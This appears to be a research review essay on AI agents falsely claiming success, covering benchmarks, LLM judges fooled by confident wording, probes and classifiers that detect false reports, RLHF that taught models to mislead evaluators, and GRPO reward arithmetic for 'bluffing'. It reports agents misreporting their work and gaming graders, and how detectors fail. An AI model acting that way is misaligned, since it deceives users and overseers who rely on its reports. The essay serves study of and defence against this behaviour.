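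The newest system cards address honesty more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concludes that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. That is compatible with its OverclaimBench result, because overclaiming was already a known problem. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instructions, so a model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later to clarify that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

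### Finishing a task and reporting it finished

An agent that leaves files unread and claims a complete review has failed at both the task and the report. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores these separately for agents in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent sees the house in the first person, and the simulator does not tell it whether an action worked. The agent is supposed to end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "on", which a program compares with the simulator's hidden record. One score measures whether the agent completed the task, and the other also requires a correct report.

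Two models with nearly the same ability can differ greatly in how reliably they report success. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each completed about 40 percent of their tasks, but Doubao completed and correctly reported 37.1 percent, while InternVL did so for only 17.4 percent. InternVL often reached the goal and then kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. Other models were too quick to report success. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0 percent of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than those in OverclaimBench, did so in 69.9 percent.

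For the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had misread what it saw or had used "success" as a way to end the episode. Some of the false reports may also have been honest errors, because the agents received no confirmation that their actions had worked.

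Help with the task did not reliably improve the reports. Chen and colleagues gave the agents two extra signals, showing when their path was blocked and when an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the model more often ended an episode without a report. The share of tasks it both completed and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 points.

### Greenblatt's hypothesis

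In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a cause for this kind of behavior in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that they often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then presented the work as finished. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, received errors showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done. When he asked about the problem, the agent already knew about it.

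Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes mainly from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. For example, if a grader checks only whether a research write-up looks complete, a model might score better by quietly leaving out the hardest experiment than by trying it and admitting failure.

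He offers this as speculation. He doubts that the models deliberately pursue apparent success, and thinks a mix of learned habits and motivated reasoning is more likely. In many of his examples, he could not tell whether the model had bad incentives or lacked the ability to do better. He also uses models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He is also unsure how much of the behavior would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

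Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost eliminated. Both forecasts assume tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling, and he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. OverclaimBench shows that models released since April still misreport, but it did not test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk.

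OverclaimBench also complicates Greenblatt's explanation, because whether an agent opened a file is easy to check. Smyth and colleagues did it with a program. The explanation would still hold if the graders used in training never made that check, or if a habit learned on harder-to-check tasks carried over to file reviews. The benchmark provides no evidence for either.

### Early stopping and poor records

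Agents might also leave work unfinished because training taught them to stop early. Redwood Research's essay describes Opus 4.5 often finishing just before it ran out of context. Greenblatt suggests that the model may have learned to do this if long attempts lost reward or failed when they reached the limit. Efforts to cut costs could have a similar effect. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that models can do less than users ask when developers push them too far toward short answers. After Stella Laurenzo, a director at AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

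Early stopping can explain why an agent opens only 41 of 100 files. It does not explain why the agent then claims to have read all 100, since it could admit the gap in one sentence. Pressure to be brief might explain why some agents omit that sentence, but it does not explain an explicit false claim, which also adds words.

An agent may also lose track of what it has read. It might list every filename, search some files, open others and keep no tally, then write the kind of summary that normally follows a complete review. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to certify. In runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest it may have recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

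Poor records could easily lead an agent to claim 240 files after reading 230, but they are a less convincing explanation when it has read only one. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Ordinary confusion should also lead some agents to say they had missed files they had read. OverclaimBench cannot detect those errors, because it labels every run that touched all the files as complete without judging what the agent said about it. Counting them would show whether agents err more often toward favorable reports.

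When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This suggests that the information was available when the model wrote its report. But the model may have taken the question as a hint that something was missing. Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes react this way when asked to look for problems. Researchers could test this by asking the same question after complete reviews and counting how often the model wrongly says it left something out.

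Even a clear tendency toward favorable reports would not show that rewards caused it. A model could have picked up the habit from human writing, where people usually describe a review after they have finished it. All of these studies measured models' behavior after training. To identify the cause, researchers would need to change the training while keeping the task the same.

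## Graders who judge success by reading the report

When a grader reads only the agent's report, the agent gains more from persuasive writing the worse the grader is at recognizing a false account. Advani measured this weakness in language models, which developers now routinely use to evaluate other models.

### False successes in customer service and personal apps

Advani's study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, appeared in June 2026 and uses published results from two benchmarks. The larger one, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change bookings or orders. A program then compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 of these conversations from eight model families. The agent had failed the task in 1,730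 of them.

Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader checked 200 labels and agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning mostly explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False successes made up about 6 percent of all conversations.

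Some of the 616 may be honest errors. The labels, unlike OverclaimBench's, don't reflect what the agent had seen. An agent might also truthfully announce a refund in a conversation that failed because the agent forgot to change an address.

The rates also differed by business, at 45 percent of failures for the airline, 47 percent for the retailer and 3 percent for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can independently check whether a fix worked, which may discourage false claims. But this is only one setting with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

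AppWorld, the other benchmark, covers personal tasks such as sending payments and managing playlists. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. The four model families are older and include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani excluded two agent designs that never wrote "fail" and runs that ended without a status. Agents recorded 75.8 percent of the remaining 1,879 failures as successes. The rate ranged from 67 percent for LLaMA-3 to 89 percent for DeepSeekCoder.

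### Five judges on tau2-bench

Advani next asked five models to judge 295 of the customer-service conversations, split roughly equally among true successes, false successes and honest failures. Each model judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted these answers into suspicion scores, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9.

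AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a suspicion score separates false successes from true ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, counting a tie as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

The judges worked under five prompting strategies. Depending on the strategy, they read the full transcript, read it without the agent's closing message, checked it against five criteria, saw only the customer's requests and the tool records, or went through it turn by turn. In a further test, three judges also received the official task specification, which lists the expected actions and grading criteria.

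| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Requests and tools only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn-by-turn instructions | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
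| Task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

Even the best result, 0.640, means Sonnet ranked about 36 pairs in 100 the wrong way round. Sonnet got this score without the closing message, which fits the idea that the message misleads judges. But DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it, and with only about 100 conversations of each kind, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

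The specification gave the judges more information than the agents had. A judge could in principle have compared the list of expected actions with the record of tool calls and found what was missing. Sonnet still scored only 0.632, and the other two stayed near 0.53. Advani concludes that the judges failed to use the information they had.

The AppWorld test of judges is less informative because it included only tasks the agent had failed, some reported falsely as successes and others reported honestly as failures. Three judges saw the agent's sequence of software calls and decided whether it had completed the task, and the best AUROC was 0.537. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" each time and score 0.5.

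### The effect of confident wording

Advani made the same comparison between false successes and honest failures on tau2-bench, where the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge and prompting strategy. At 0.25, a judge rates the honest failure as more suspicious in three out of four pairs. This is partly reasonable, because an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence that it did.

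For GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, conversations with assertive wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than conversations worded as honest failures, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was still 0.25 to 0.36 after Advani removed explicit markers of failure from the honest group.

The two groups of conversations could differ in more than their wording, so Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. In one case, the agent's statement that a refund needed manual approval became a claim that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that had contained explicit admissions of failure, or about a quarter.

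### From fooled judges to trained agents

Advani found that judges often accept false claims in finished transcripts. The study did not train any agents against these judges, so we can only infer that training would teach agents to make more such claims. The arithmetic of GRPO supports that inference.

Suppose the reward is the judge's estimate that the task is complete, and all eight rollouts of a hard task fail. Four admit failure and get 0.3 each, while four claim success and get 0.6 each. These rewards are invented, but the 0.3 difference is within the range Advani measured. The average reward is 0.45, so each false claim gets an advantage of +0.15 and each admission gets −0.15. If the reward were based on the true outcome, all eight would get 0 and training would favor neither kind of report.

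The effect could be much weaker in practice. If a model rarely makes false claims, training would have few of them to reinforce. The developer could also use a stronger judge than Advani's five, which are all older models, or let the judge query the database.

### Training against readers who could not check

An earlier experiment did train models against a grader of this kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward. These predictions can differ from the judgments people would make, and people can approve wrong answers.

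Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. They tried two reward models, a task-specific one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They also trained a programming model without a reward model. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the brief checks that people tended to make.

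They then had people evaluate outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
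|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they did not seem to be trying less hard. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the evaluators' tests, even when the code was wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

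The paper said that standard RLHF can cause this by accident. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. While trying to extend the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. The story model therefore usually could not find the right answer. The reward model could not recognize it either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story. Training could still make the arguments sound more convincing.

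Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, though it learned little beyond guessing. The missing text clearly explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the change of model or the added reasoning must also have affected how it exploited the reward.

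Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. The paper had not mentioned this reason, and its human evaluators did have the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the story to both models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, and its effects are probably larger than ordinary training would produce.

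Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still stands. It is also unknown whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers, about 28 percent of the total, would be more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they found that its code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs that people struggled to read.

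The flaw makes the story experiment more relevant to graders who see only a report. The reward model read arguments it had no way to check, and training against it produced wrong answers that people found more convincing. However, the arguments came from a small model and were about stories, not the model's own work. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often ordinary training with paid annotators leads models to act on it.

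### Detectors that read the transcript

If judges are easily misled, a developer could look for other signs of a false report. Advani trained simple classifiers to recognize words and word pairs typical of false successes. On tau2-bench tasks outside their training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The main version took about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

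When this classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 conversations were false successes, a reviewer would read the 100 flagged conversations and find about 50 of the 70.

Advani compares the classifier's 72 percent with 13 percent for the best judge, but the comparison is uneven. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test conversations and about 45 percent of the judge's. At 45 percent, a judge that flags only 10 percent of conversations can catch at most about 22 percent of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, 0.83 to 0.64, and AUROC does not depend on these proportions.

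A version of Advani's classifier that never saw the closing message did almost as well, so the classifier seems unlikely to owe most of its success to learning the labeling rule, which used that message in part. But it relies on vocabulary specific to each business. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69. Using 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business raised a simpler version to between 0.79 and 0.83.

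The classifier may also have missed 40 of the 50 rewritten conversations. All 50 had become false successes by the study's own definition, but the classifier gave only 10 of them a better-than-even chance of being one. Advani instead reports those 10 as a 20 percent rate of fooling the classifier.

On AppWorld, a classifier given only the sequence of software calls reached 0.95. Agents that falsely recorded success had often looked up information repeatedly without changing anything. This signal does not depend on what the agent writes, but the data again contained only failures, so the result does not show that the classifier could tell false claims of success from true ones.

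### Probes that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Probing had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on the programming model they had trained, it did little better than chance.

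Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, had more success with a probe they trained on examples of agents' false reports. They gave three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, both possible and impossible tasks. In some of the impossible ones, the file-reading tool was broken or the document to download did not exist. Of the 3,210 runs, 940 ended with a report that falsely claimed or implied completion. The probe estimates the probability that a report is false by combining activations from the agent's first step, its last few steps and the moment before the report.

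The probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.934, depending on the model. The best language-model judge scored 0.844, much better than any judge on tau2-bench, so judges are not always close to chance. These judges could see the files the agent had produced, and a broken tool may be easier to notice than a wrong change to a booking.

Part of the probe's score may come from recognizing impossible tasks, because every false report came from one. Of the 2,270 faithful runs, 1,431 were successes on possible tasks. A probe that perfectly identified impossible tasks but could not tell honest reports from false ones would score about 0.82. The actual scores are higher, so the probe seems to detect something about the report as well.

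Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents while they worked. When the estimated risk rose above 0.5, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had obtained. When urged not to give up, Qwen3-8B made false reports in 80.9 percent of runs without this correction and 19.7 percent with it. Asking for honesty in the original prompt lowered the rate to 33.1 percent on its own and to 9.8 percent when combined with the correction.

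These correction tests used only impossible tasks, so they do not show whether the warnings would make an agent doubt work it had completed. That could matter because about a quarter of the probe's alarms in the detection tests were false. Xu and colleagues also did not test the same warning without the probe, so the warning's instructions may explain much of the improvement.

The probe can also fail on unfamiliar work. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the probe's training data, its AUROC on those tasks fell to 0.498 for Qwen3-8B. A few labeled examples of each kind brought it back up to 0.842. In another case, an agent had to find a puzzle's answer in a presentation that contained only random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the problem, and the probe's estimate of the risk of a false report was below 0.1 percent.

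Neither Advani nor Xu and colleagues used their detectors as a reward. If a developer did, training would reinforce whatever lowered the detector's score. That could be an honest report, or a false one with different wording or different activations. The developer would have to check the environment to tell which.

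## When an unproven claim pays more than an honest one

The judges in Advani's study approved false reports because they mistook them for true ones. A developer can create a similar incentive to misreport even with a checker that makes no mistakes, by also rewarding claims that the checker cannot test.

A model that reviews Python programs can support the answer "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run that input to confirm the failure. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct", because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. A developer may reward "correct" anyway, since some of the programs are correct and training would otherwise never favor saying so. But the model then earns the same reward for calling a buggy program correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov call this false verdict a bluff and work out when GRPO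 teaches a model to give it.

### The payoff condition

The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", which requires no proof, and r for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that works. If the counterexample fails, it receives 0. On buggy programs, a share p of the model's counterexamples work, so an honest attempt earns pr on average, while falsely answering "correct" always earns b.

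If k of the n rollouts on a buggy program bluff and the other n − k attempt a counterexample, the group's expected average reward is

[k × b + (n − k) × pr] / n

Subtracting this from b and from pr gives the expected advantages:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Both fractions are positive whenever the group contains a bluff and an attempt, so the direction of training depends only on the ratio pr/b. Training favors honest attempts when this ratio is above 1.

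Suppose a bluff gets a reward of b = 1, a working counterexample gets r = 1, and a failed one gets 0. Four of eight rollouts bluff, and the other four attempt a counterexample, three of them successfully. The average reward is 0.875, so each bluff and each working counterexample has an advantage of +0.125, and the failed counterexample has −0.875. The advantages sum to +0.5 for the bluffs and −0.5 for the attempts, so training favors bluffing even though the model proved the bug in three of four attempts. If the developer raises r to 2, the average becomes 1.25, and the sums become −1 for the bluffs and +1 for the attempts. Bluffing and attempting a counterexample have the same expected reward when r = b/p, where p is the success rate of the attempts, which is about 1.33b in this example.

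A low acceptance rate is less dangerous when unproven claims earn nothing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but wrong answers earned nothing either, so training had no safe alternative to favor. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, so the faulty checker delayed its training but did not make it collapse.

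### The pull from correct programs

The comparison of pr with b applies only to buggy programs. On a correct program no counterexample can work, so the verdict "buggy" always gets a reward of 0 and "correct" gets b. Training on these programs rightly makes the model more likely to answer "correct". But the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so this training also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct.

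Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition as κ (kappa). To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

W_o and W_t measure how much the model's verdicts still vary on correct programs and buggy programs, respectively. If the model answers "buggy" with probability h, a program adds h(1 − h) to the total for its group. That is 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally likely, about 0.01 when the model gives one of them 99 percent of the time, and zero when it always gives the same one.

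The term c is the average reward the model loses by calling a correct program buggy, and it equals b in the code experiments. The coupling s compares how much training on correct programs shifts the model's verdicts on buggy ones with how much training on buggy programs shifts them. It would be 0 if the verdicts on the two kinds moved independently, and 1 if training shifted both alike. The term p̃ is the success rate p, weighted toward programs the model is still undecided about.

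For one 3-billion-parameter code model, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89 before reinforcement learning, so κ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate p̃ was 0.67, below its plain rate p of 0.735. In terms of the plain rate, honesty would rise from the first step only if pr/b exceeded about 2.1.

This requirement weakens during training because W_o shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, and κ falls with it. The condition can then come close to the simple comparison of pr with b, provided some honest attempts remain.

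### Logic puzzles, code and arithmetic

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. In each puzzle, the model has to decide whether a goal follows from the facts. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either kind of evidence. They gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer would correspond to "correct" in code review. The puzzles needed proofs two or three steps deep.

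The code task used short Python programs with known solutions, and each buggy version was made by changing a solution in one place. The two models were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. Hidden tests could have identified the buggy versions, but the reward did not depend on those tests, so each buggy version stood in for a program whose bug real tests would miss.

In the third task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems and could answer "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ (lambda) for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so this is the same problem with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Answering earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" when λ is below p/(1 − p), which was about 2.34 for this model.

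On the puzzles and code, honesty is the share of held-out underivable puzzles or buggy programs on which the model gives the honest verdict, even if its evidence doesn't work. On the math problems, it is the share the model answers. A run survives if honesty is at least 60 percent at its last evaluation and collapses if it is 20 percent or less.

| Task | p before training | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run survived at pr/b = |
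|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Math with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, although some code runs between 1 and 2 ended undecided. Below 1, collapse could be quick. On two-step puzzles with pr/b at 0.80, one model went from 85 percent honest after 20 training steps to 1 percent after 40.

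On the math problems, when Bottman and Oblomkov set the penalty at four times the break-even value, the model collapsed into answering "I don't know" on at least 99 percent of held-out problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. The same arithmetic that produces favorable reports produced these claims of ignorance, because "I don't know" was the safe choice.

### Survival below the threshold

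Some runs survived with pr/b slightly below 1 because p is not fixed. Honest attempts that work earn reward, so training also improves the evidence the model supplies, even as bluffs crowd out honest attempts. The race in the title is between these two effects. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises far enough while honest attempts are still common, but if they disappear first, GRPO has none left to reinforce.

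To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery in some runs. The lottery rewarded an honest verdict with r at a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the evidence worked. An honest verdict therefore had the same average reward at the start as with the checker, but better evidence did not increase it.

On two-step puzzles that started at pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty, then recovered to 68 to 85 percent. All four lottery runs collapsed. The success rate in the checked runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought pr/b just above 1. Very little of this rise during training came from the model attempting only easier puzzles. Across all nine matched pairs that started below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed, while every lottery run collapsed.

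The result of a single run near the threshold is hard to predict. At 0.93, two runs that differed only in the order of their data looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one ended 76 percent honest and the other 35 percent. The run that survived had at first fallen further. Bottman and Oblomkov were better at predicting the odds of survival. Before running three-step puzzles at 0.92, they recorded a forecast that each checked run had a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended 20 to 47 percent honest, and all three lottery runs ended below 1 percent.

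### The early dip and the ceiling

Above the threshold, honesty can fall before it recovers, so a developer who stops a run early could wrongly conclude that the reward does not work. On two-step puzzles at pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25, honesty first fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then returned to between 94 and 98 percent. The drop was far larger on code. At 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from labeling 66 percent of buggy programs as buggy to labeling none of them that way at step 30. The rate had risen to 39 percent by step 100, when training ended.

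Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the dip to the correct programs in the training set, which pulled the model toward answering "correct". When they trained the same model at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared and the model called 92 percent of held-out buggy programs buggy by step 10. But by step 30 it called no correct programs correct, down from 80 percent before training, because the training set had no correct programs to counteract the push toward "buggy".

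Raising r can have a similar effect even when the training set includes correct programs. The push toward "buggy" on buggy programs carries over to correct ones, and above a certain ratio it outweighs their own pull toward "correct". This ceiling lies at

p̃r/b = 1 + (W_o × c) / (s′ × W_t × b)

where s′ compares how far training on buggy programs shifts the verdict on correct ones with how far training on correct programs does. For both code models, the values measured before training put the ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.2.

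| Model | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% |
| | 2.00 | 66% | 78% |
| | 3.00 | 87% | 52% |

The figures for trained models come from step 100. At a ratio of 3, both models found more of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. They received no reward for those false alarms, since a correct program has no working counterexample. They had learned to answer "buggy" on programs where that was right and highly rewarded, and the habit carried over to correct programs.

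Each figure for a trained model comes from a single run, and Bottman and Oblomkov tried no ratio between 2 and 3. The runs are therefore consistent with a ceiling near 2.2 but do not locate it precisely. On the two-step puzzles, the predicted ceiling was near 4, above every ratio they tried, and higher rewards did little harm.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found related behavior in models that repair programs. They trained models only on buggy programs, with a reward for passing tests, then asked them to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. Training reduced the share of these programs that the models left untouched, from 30.6 to 19.3 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 31.1 to 26.9 percent for one with 27 billion. This resembles the run on buggy programs alone more than the effect of too large a reward, because the training set never included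 a program that needed no repair. Although the smaller model edited more of the correct programs after training, it broke slightly fewer of them.

Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for precise edits, based on how many of the changed lines were needed to fix the bug. The 4-billion-parameter model now left 48 percent of correct programs untouched, even though it still had not trained on any. Rewarding specific evidence may therefore reduce false alarms, but this experiment measured unnecessary edits, not the model's statements about bugs.

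### Paying generously first

If honest attempts need time to improve, a developer can start with a high r and lower it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training with the checker while pr/b is above 1, then lowering r once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower r. Lowering r helps because a ratio that stays high may produce false alarms.

They tested this on two-step puzzles by training a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cutting the ratio to 0.95, still calculated from the original p of 0.77. The model's success rate had risen to about 0.87, so the ratio calculated from its current success rate was 1.06 after the cut. The model stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest for another 100 steps. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest before recovering.

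The three-step puzzles were a harder test of the schedule, because models trained at 0.92 from the start had not recovered within 160 steps. Here the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, so b was 0. This phase raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. In three further runs at the lower reward, the model stayed at least 67 percent honest and ended at 78 to 82 percent.

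The checker also mattered in the generous phase. After a generous phase that used the lottery, a model on two-step puzzles fell to 29 percent when Bottman and Oblomkov cut its reward, then recovered to 83 percent. They did not try the schedule on code, where the ceiling was lower and a generous phase could itself teach the model to call correct programs buggy.

A developer can avoid the problem by giving no reward for unproven claims, provided a checker can test both verdicts. In the generous phases with b = 0, the puzzle models stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent honest. A developer can't do this for code review, because no test can prove a program correct.

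### What the collapsed models still represented

A model that always answers "derivable" may have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, or it may have kept that ability and changed only its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the two-step model's activations before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had started from the two-step model and collapsed. The probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

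This is why they call the behavior bluffing. The activations still distinguished puzzles on which the models now gave the same answer, so lost information does not explain the false verdicts. However, the probe reads the activations just before the model answers, and its success does not show that the model uses this information to choose a verdict.

The probe would also have worked poorly as an alarm without adjustment. Training had shifted its scores so far that, at the original cutoff, it classified 55 to 98 percent of underivable puzzles as derivable. A developer would have needed fresh puzzles with known answers to set a new cutoff.

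### A hypothetical strike-assessment agent

The payoff condition could apply to battle damage assessment if a developer rewarded one conclusion without proof but required evidence for the other. The example below is an inference from the code and puzzle experiments, and its rewards and acceptance rates are invented.

Suppose an agent reviews each strike and reports the target as either "destroyed" or "survived". Confirming that a target no longer works can take weeks, so the developer gives a reward of b for "destroyed" immediately. A report of "survived" may lead to another strike, so the developer gives a reward of r for it only if the agent supplies imagery that a reviewer accepts. For targets that did survive, reviewers accept the agent's imagery with probability p = 0.6.

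If b and r are equal, pr/b is 0.6. After a failed strike, a false report of destruction always earns b, while an honest report earns 0.6b on average. Suppose three of eight rollouts report "destroyed" and five report "survived", with three of the five having their images accepted. The average reward is 0.75b, so each false report gets an advantage of +0.25b. The three accepted honest reports also get +0.25b each, but the two rejected ones get −0.75b each, so the five honest reports total −0.75b. For honest reports to earn more on average than false ones, r must exceed b/0.6, or about 1.67b.

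That figure leaves out successful strikes, for which "destroyed" is the right answer. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of destroyed and surviving targets, the agent is equally undecided about both, and training on either kind shifts its verdicts on both by the same amount. Then κ is 1, and the agent would become more honest about failed strikes from the first step only if r exceeded about 3.33b. Under the same assumptions, this value is also the ceiling for r, above which the agent would start to report destroyed targets as surviving.

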